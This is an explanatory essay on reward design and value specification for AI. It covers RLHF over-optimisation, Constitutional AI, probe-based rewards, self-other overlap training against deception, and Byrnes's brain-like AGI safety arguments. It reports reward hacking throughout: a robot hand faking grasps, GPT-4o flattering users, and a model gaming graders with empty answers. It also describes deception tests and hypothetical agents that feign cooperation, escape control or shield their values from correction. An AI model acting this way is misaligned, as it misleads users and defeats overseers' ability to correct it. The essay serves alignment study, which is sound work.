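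Another reviewer distinguished four things that Tyre's essay treats as one. People who seek status rely on their world models and can plan for years, as Tyre says. But their various status-related motives may not serve a single purpose, and nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at exactly that. Engineers start with a target, so they would need what the AI pursues to match it precisely. The desire for status therefore shows that simple drives can lead people to pursue abstract things in sophisticated ways over long periods, but not that a designer could choose which things.

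### Is training an AI anything like evolution?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against an assumption both sides share, that evolution resembles the training of an AI. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect one often cite humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

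Pope attributes that growth to an unusual arrangement of two learning processes. Evolution adjusts the genome once a generation, while a brain that adjusts to its experience twice a second would make about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, but human culture preserved some of it. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learned reached the next generation, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers don't train a network for billions of steps, delete what it learned and then make one small change to the code, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden growth in AI.

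Pope makes a similar argument about contraception. A modern person's brain learned entirely in the modern environment, from innate rewards and from errors in its predictions. He therefore compares ancestral and modern people to two training runs on different data. The usual account treats them as one system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and whose goals failed to carry over to the modern one.

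Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, then published a response, in which he notes that Pope doesn't claim evolution supports his own position, only that it supports nobody's. Pope replied by objecting to attempts to "rescue" evolution as an informative analogy for other aspects of AI development. The original argument cited evolution as evidence of general factors that would also affect AI, so Pope thinks it fails if the cause of the jump in human capabilities is absent from AI training.

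Pope makes a good point about separate training runs, but engineers can still learn something from contraception. The innate reward attached to sex was a good proxy for having children until people learned to have sex without having children. An engineer who rewards a proxy can have the same problem, even if the AI learns in exactly the circumstances where it will be used. Tyre suggested that the desire for status supports optimism about AI, but it can't do so if evolution can't support pessimism.

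Pope considers learning within a lifetime more informative than evolution, though he adds that this is a very low bar. If AI training is compared to lifetime learning, the genome corresponds to the code and reward function that engineers write, and a childhood corresponds to a training run. The argument from human values also relies on this comparison, because it is about whether a fixed set of rewards and learning rules can make a learner care about abstract things, however those rewards and rules came about.

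### What evolution had that engineers lack

Evolution tested reward functions in vast numbers of animals over millions of generations, and each failure usually harmed only the animal that had it. Engineers can plan ahead and experiment on small systems, but they can't safely let a very powerful one fail many times. Evolution also worked in a fairly stable environment, where eyes, mothers and sugar kept roughly the same significance for long enough that simple cues remained good proxies. An AI may have to work in conditions its designers never saw, including some it created itself.

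Poor proxies were also less dangerous in animals because no single animal had much power. A person who enjoys other people's smiles can tell jokes or do favours, but can't easily force the whole world to smile. A much more powerful AI might find an easy way to produce the rewarded signal on a large scale, as with the plastic trees. People have also been unable to rewire their own innate drives, whereas an AI that can do AI research might be able to change its own training or code.

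Finally, evolution only had to succeed on average. Suppose a drive to care about others fails to develop in one person out of a hundred. The other 99 can still cooperate, and restrain the exception if necessary. If engineers face the same risk when they train an AI and then run a million copies of it, there is a 1 per cent chance that every copy has the fault. Training many different systems would spread the risk, unless they all failed for the same reason.

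Engineers have advantages too. They can write whatever reward function they like, without waiting for a useful mutation. They can record the activity of every unit in a network, show it thousands of pictures of trees, and look for a pattern that distinguishes trees from lampposts. Presenting the examples is easy with an artificial network, though it would be the hard part with a brain. Researchers may still misinterpret the pattern they find.

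### Knowing a value and having it

The largest difference may be that engineers can now start with a system that already represents many human concepts. A language model picks these up by learning to predict human writing, which often refers to trees, promises, insults and reputations. Engineers can do this training first and decide afterwards what the system should pursue, which the genome cannot do.

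In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and did what people meant instead of taking their words literally. Barnett argued that people could now use a model's understanding to evaluate outcomes, which made human values easier to specify than some had expected. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted AIs would fail to understand human values.

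One commenter summarised the disagreement in terms of how much information an engineer must supply. Complicated human values seem to require a very long description, but a short program could now query a language model about what is good and get the details from it. The commenter took Yudkowsky's answer to be that a description of human values, however short, doesn't make an AI care about them.

Another commenter thought that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked about their values, while MIRI's researchers meant what people would want after a long and idealised process of reflection. GPT-4 could provide the first, because any ordinary person can. It is much less clear that a model can provide the second by imitating what people have already written.

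Two parts of the genome's problem largely disappear for concepts that a language model already has. Engineers can look for a concept after it has formed, so they don't have to guess where it will form. They also don't need a simple sensory cue to label it, because they can use the model's own answers as labels. A language model can often identify an insult in a polite sentence, and Rita's remark would be a fairly easy case.

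Designers still have to make the AI's choices depend on the concept in the right way. A confidence trickster needs to understand honesty well to know what his victims will trust. Evolutionary biologists understand genetic fitness better than anyone, but few of them try to maximise it. An AI could likewise give excellent answers about human welfare because it predicts human writing well, or because people reward it for good answers, while its actions served some other goal. Understanding the concept does help, but only by giving a desire something to attach to. Evolution couldn't attach a drive to genetic fitness when nobody had the concept, and designers no longer face that obstacle with human welfare.

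Wentworth's problem also remains. A language model's concept of a good outcome comes from what people have written, so it may share their mistakes or confuse a good outcome with a convincing description of one. Such errors are more serious when an AI uses the model to judge plans. Suppose the model scores 1,000 plans correctly except for 10 bad ones, which it scores highest. It is right about 99 per cent of the plans, but an AI that chooses the plan with the highest score will choose a bad one.

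## Specifying rewards over concepts an AI learns for itself

How easily an AI finds plans that get the wrong score depends on where the scores come from. Engineers can base a score on a concept the AI has learned for itself in several ways, most of which resemble one of the proposals for how the brain does this.

### Learning the score from people's choices

The most widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers from a language model and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

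P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 73 per cent. If the person does choose A, training moves the two scores slightly further apart, but if they choose B, it moves the scores closer together by almost three times as much. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly.

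Training a reward model on people's choices works like Cannell's proxy matching, with the choices in place of the innate detector. Training picks out whichever learned features predict the choices, so engineers don't need to know where the model represents the concept of a good answer. The choices can also reflect much subtler distinctions than a detector for face-like blobs could make. For example, a person can recognise a polite snub.

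But people can label only what they notice. In 2017 OpenAI used people's judgements of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like it was grasping. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that training language models on human feedback did not make them better at difficult reading and programming tasks, but did make people who checked their work under time pressure more likely to accept wrong answers.

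Even with accurate labels, the reward model only approximates the judgements it learned from. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured what happens when an AI trains hard against such an approximation. Human judges would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for them, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. As the researchers optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, that model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the large model's score followed the formula

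true score = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those the language model originally gave, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and falls back to zero when *d* is 10. Researchers call this decline over-optimisation. Larger reward models and more data delay it, and engineers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

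Collecting new judgements also helps. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole process over several rounds, again with a model in place of the human judges. Over-optimisation and the improvements both tended to shrink from round to round. A language model that had over-optimised in an early round often failed to recover unless the researchers restarted from the original model.

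The problem also affects products. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that the new reward had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

### Describing the concept in words

Engineers can also write down what they want. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. In this method, a language model reads a written principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices replace some of the human choices used to train the reward model. A reader of Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) observed that developers now write long specifications or constitutions, which another language model interprets to produce the reward. Anthropic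 published a much longer constitution in January 2026, and says its Claude models use it to rank possible responses, among other things.

With this method, engineers can name a concept without having to locate it. The principle "don't humiliate people" works if the grader understands humiliation. A genome can't do this because the brain has no innate language for reading instructions. The nearest human equivalent is upbringing, as when a child comes to dislike a neighbour after hearing that he is a thief. But the child already cares about theft or about what adults say, whereas the AI may start with no interest in the principle and learn only what the grader rewards.

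The grader's understanding thus becomes the proxy, and it can be poor. Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models to check answers to reasoning problems against the correct ones. The graders often accepted an answer that was only a colon or a phrase promising a step-by-step solution. In one training run, the AI being trained learned to give such answers and stopped solving the problems. The researchers made a grader much more reliable by training it on examples of these empty answers, but they had to know about the fault to do so.

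Vague principles pose a different problem, because there is no reference answer to check the grader against. If the grader scores flattery as respect, the AI will learn to flatter, and every other grader that makes the same mistake will also give its answers high scores.

### Reading the concept inside the network

A language model's internal activity can contain a better judgement than its output does. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used this activity as a source of reward. They read it with probes, small classifiers that estimate the probability that some concept applies. A probe closely resembles Byrnes's short-term predictor, with the network's learned activity as its context and an outside label as its supervisor.

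The researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. They gave Gemma 3, a fairly small open model from Google, questions that called for long answers on subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in the answers and searched the web to check them. The researchers used the results to train one probe to find claims in the text and another to estimate whether each claim was false.

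When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the mistake. The researchers multiplied this estimate by Gemma's own ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic, and used the result as the reward.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model when it generated 32 responses to each alarm and used the best. Only 10 percentage points of this came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from resolving individual mistakes, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which seems to have made Gemma more careful in the rest of the text. An untrained Gemma with the same alarms and inserted corrections produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations.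 Much of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model, and less from training it.

The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, as many as before training, and did about as well on standard tests. The rewards for the first 300 training steps cost roughly $3,800 to compute, whereas using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,000. The probes also picked better corrections than Gemma did when asked to grade its own from 1 to 10. Choosing the best of 256 corrections by Gemma's grades gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points lower than choosing with the probes.

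The alarm caught only 56 per cent of hallucinations, and Gemma mishandled 42 per cent of the ones it caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a consistent error by Gemini could have affected both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

Training a network on this kind of reward can make the probe unreliable, because the network may learn to change the activity that the probe reads without changing the behaviour that the probe was meant to detect. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that simple versions of the method have this problem. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes therefore read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could change the reward only by changing what it wrote. The probes remained accurate throughout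 training, even when the researchers later applied them to the trained model itself, though Prasad and colleagues say that further optimisation might change this.

Engineers who use a probe for training also lose it as an independent check. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help only if a network that learned to evade detection by the first set could still be caught by the second.

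Factual accuracy is unusually easy to check, because a web search can usually settle whether a claim is true. In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes considered a more ambitious target, "human flourishing". An engineer would find the pattern of activity that represents this concept in an AI's world model and make the AI value whatever activates the pattern. Byrnes asks how anyone could tell that the pattern means human flourishing and not a person saying the words "human flourishing", perhaps in a YouTube video. Varied examples could separate these meanings, just as seeing grass without its mother could help a gosling tell the two apart. But the engineer would have to think of the alternative meanings first, and people disagree about which examples show flourishing.

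Other researchers have taken rewards from a model's internal activity without training a probe for a particular concept. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such methods, including one that uses this activity to choose the best of several answers. It adds that earlier work had not established how the network organises this information.

### Rewards for agents that never stop learning

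Byrnes expects future AIs to learn from reward throughout their lives, as animals do, and doubts that anyone knows how to make such an agent care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he points out that the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but largely determines what the agent does. If a superhuman Othello program had been rewarded for losing instead of winning, it would have become superhumanly good at losing. Yet he says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it.

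As with the child whose parents punish stealing, a negative reward for lying is also a negative reward for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to detected lies. In *Reward Function Design*, a companion piece from 2025, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's outward actions and their effects on the world. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent with such rewards will eventually pretend to cooperate while looking for ways to escape control. This prediction is theoretical, and it assumes the agent will learn the general lesson that it can benefit from breaking rules undetected.

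Byrnes thinks that human social drives avoid this problem because they respond to thoughts. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of secret bargains. On the first day, he can spare 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, he can get his wife a bubble tea by destroying a planet of billions of happy aliens, and he refuses, even though nobody would find out. An AI that had repeatedly profited from undetected harm would have learned to accept. On his theory of social instincts, the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, so harming them always has a consequence for him.

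By this definition, Goodfire's reward is still behaviourist. The frozen copy reads only the text that the trained model writes, so the reward would be the same whether the model corrected a claim out of honesty or for some other reason. Reading the trained model's own activity would be closer to what Byrnes has in mind, but training is most likely to spoil the probe in that setup. The brain may face a similar risk, which Byrnes's social circuit partly avoids by switching off learning in the predictor when a person is thinking about someone else.

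An engineer who wanted to copy that circuit would have to decide which parts to include. The four kinds of reward in *Social drives 1* all come from one mechanism, so spite would come with sympathy and the wish for approval. The engineer could fix the friend-or-enemy variable so that the AI saw everyone as a friend, which in the formula for Zoe would remove the pleasure in other people's misery. But the AI would then value a bully's enjoyment in the same way as anyone else's. It would also still want people to be pleased with it, and could flatter or manipulate them to achieve this. Nobody has yet found the human circuit, so it is unclear which parts would work without the others.

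*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* identifies three further ways in which this approach could fail:

- The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. People extend sympathy to pets and fictional characters and withhold it from some other people, so an AI with similar drives might care about other AIs more than about humans.
- Honesty and helpfulness might depend on a rough balance of power. Most people have to live with others who can reward or punish them, but a far more powerful AI would not.
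- Desires about how the world will end up might gradually overpower the wish to be honest and helpful.

Byrnes had earlier illustrated the starting point of the third problem with an AI that makes paperclips. It would score each plan on how well it fits the concept "there will be lots of paperclips" and on how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combine the two scores. If both scores run from 0 to 1 and the AI adds them, a plan that scores 0.7 on each beats one that scores 1 for paperclips and 0 for human control. But if the paperclip score has no upper limit, a plan that makes enough paperclips will win no matter what it does to the humans. Even with a limit, the AI could find plans that fit its concept of human control but that people would regard as a loss of control.

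*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* summarises the 2026 edition of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, which lists reward function design as a research priority. He gives it four stars out of five, or five if the work is closely aimed at alignment. He also advises engineers to give little weight to the initial training environment of an agent that keeps learning, because its desires will come to depend on its reward function and the world it works in. Similarly, parents can shape a child's behaviour at home, but an adult who has lived in a distant city for years will have adopted whatever habits suit life there.

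Engineers currently fix bad reward functions by training an agent, seeing what it does wrong and changing the code. Byrnes thinks this will work for a while, until an agent is capable enough to anticipate the correction and hide its goals. His research has so far produced ways of thinking about the problem, but he says he does not have a reward function that would solve it.

### Making an AI represent others as it represents itself

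Byrnes's social circuit needs some overlap between thoughts of one's own feelings and thoughts of another person's. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to create this kind of overlap in artificial networks to make them less deceptive. They took the idea from research on empathy, including findings that unusually altruistic people show more overlap than others and people with psychopathic traits show less.

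Their method needs no judgements of what is honest. It uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one pair, the model reads that it wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself, then that a burglar called Bob wants to steal the item and it has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers recorded the activity of one layer of the network for each prompt. If *sᵢ* and *oᵢ* are the activities of unit *i* for the prompts about self and other, training reduces

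*D* = average over all units of (*sᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

To test the result, the researchers told the model that it was in a house with Bob, where one room held a cheap item and another an expensive one. Both the model and Bob wanted to steal the expensive item. Bob asked where it was, and sending him to the cheap one counted as deception. The items and rooms differed from those in training.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | After asking the model to be honest | After overlap training |
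|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the two smaller models always correctly said where Bob thought it was, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by about 5 per cent for the two larger models but did not fall for Mistral. In a new scenario about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving, but Mistral still deceived more than 99 per cent of the time.

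The exact rates probably depend heavily on the details of the test. An abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS conference's website reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral, while the full paper reports a fall from 73.6 to 17.3 per cent. In every scenario, the model also has to name one of two places, so it may have learned little more than to name the one with the valuable thing in it. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simplified and propose testing models that conceal their intentions over long periods.

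They also trained a simulated agent that could lead another agent into a trap. The blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal. The red agent did not know, and followed blue. Blue first learned to lure red to the wrong landmark. The researchers then added overlap training while still rewarding the deception, and blue came to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

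This result is less impressive than it looks because "self" and "other" had a particular meaning in this experiment. Blue's "self" activity was recorded when red was out of range, and its "other" activity in the same situation with red placed nearby. Making the two alike teaches blue to act as though red weren't there. An agent that ignores its companion will head straight for the goal and look honest, without considering the companion's interests. This could also explain why the researchers could tell deceptive agents from honest ones by their self-other overlap, since an agent has to respond to its victim's presence to deceive it.

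Overlap could also produce the wrong behaviour when people and AIs want different things. It favours honesty with Bob because he and the model want the same item. If an AI wants more computing power and a user wants a quiet evening, treating the user as itself might lead the AI to offer the user computing power. Byrnes's circuit instead detects how the other person feels and keeps that feeling separate from one's own.

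It is also doubtful whether the overlap would last. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that a competent learner forms separate feelings about separate situations unless something prevents it. If an agent kept earning rewards for deception, it would have a strong incentive to relearn the difference once the overlap training ended. Engineers could continue that training indefinitely, but it would keep working against the agent's rewards.

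### When should the labels stop?

With each of these methods, engineers still have to decide how long the AI should keep learning what to value. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the tradeoff. The longer training continues, the more closely the AI's desires fit its reward function, including the function's mistakes. If the reward includes human feedback, for instance, the AI might learn to kidnap people's families to force them to give positive feedback. If training stops early, the AI's desires depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, and they may be ambiguous in new situations.

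The delta rule from the gosling example shows both dangers. Suppose engineers want an AI to value living trees. At first the AI has only the concept "tall and leafy", to which a predictor has learned to give a weight of 1. The AI later acquires the concept "grows", which starts with a weight of 0. A living tree activates both concepts, and a plastic tree activates only the first. The predictor then updates on living and plastic trees in turn, with a learning rate of 0.5.

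| State of the predictor | Value of a living tree | Value of a plastic tree |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen before the AI learns the concept "grows" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After ten pairs with correct labels | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| After ten more pairs in which every plastic tree fools the person labelling it | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The frozen predictor can't be corrupted, but it will never learn that plastic trees are worthless. The predictor that keeps learning corrects its mistake of valuing them, then makes it again. The best time to freeze it would be after the first ten pairs, but the engineers could recognise that moment only if they knew when people had begun to mistake plastic trees for living ones. The AI may also have caused people's mistake, since a predictor that still assigns some value to plastic trees gives the AI a reason to make convincing ones.

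A gosling can safely stop learning what its mother looks like because she will look much the same next week. Byrnes thinks that switching off all updating at a fixed time is too crude for an AI. He suggests blocking only certain kinds of update in certain situations, though he doesn't claim to know which ones.

An agent may also make the decision itself instead of leaving it to the engineers. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding if they took it, but they reject the plan because of their learned values, so the reward never changes those values. Some people already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. In a sense, they are editing their own reward function. Most people would applaud this, but an AI with mistaken values could protect them from correction in the same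 way.

### When the concepts themselves change

Even a goal that starts out correct may lose its meaning when the AI improves its world model. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's goal assigns values to the states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain the old states, so the goal is not defined for any of the new ones.

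De Blanc suggested looking for a correspondence between the two models. A new state should correspond to old states that behave in a similar way when the agent takes the same actions. The correspondence can be a matter of degree, so that

value of new state *s* = sum over old states *o* of (degree to which *s* corresponds to *o*) × (value of *o*)

Suppose the old model contained only "tree", worth 1, and "not a tree", worth 0. The new model also contains plastic trees, which stand still and can be climbed, like trees in the old model, but don't grow. If this makes a plastic tree correspond 60 per cent to "tree" and 40 per cent to "not a tree", its value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. An engineer who cared about living things would have given it 0. The procedure gives the agent a definite goal in the new model, but it doesn't use any information about why anyone valued trees.

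People go through milder versions of this and usually keep their attachments. A baby growing into an adult loses nearly every feature that first endeared it to its parents, yet most parents go on loving their child. The change is gradual, and the parents have new experiences with the child at every stage, so a predictor in the brain would have time to adjust. When the change is sudden, as after a severe brain injury, relatives sometimes feel that the person they loved has gone, though even close families can disagree about this. An AI that rebuilt its world model in an afternoon might have no chance to adjust gradually.

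In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes offers one reason to hope that an AI that valued human flourishing wouldn't redefine it. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't solve the problem by convincing themselves that "the moon" was a paper circle taped to the ceiling. They would judge that plan by their present values and reject it because it would do nothing for the real moon. A reader of the essay remarked that people fail at this all the time. The argument also applies only to changes that an agent considers in advance, and most changes in a learner's concepts happen without any decision.

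This kind of drift is already a practical problem for methods that read concepts inside a network. Goodfire says that understanding how the meanings of a network's parts change during training may be the hardest problem its approach faces, because a tool fitted to the network early on can go out of date. In the 2026 edition of his series, Byrnes objects that an AI that never stops learning would have to keep pausing for people to reanalyse it, and that a less careful company could run its own AI without these pauses. Automated tools might reduce the delay, but a new probe would still need new labels, and by then the AI might be better at misleading the people or models that supply them.
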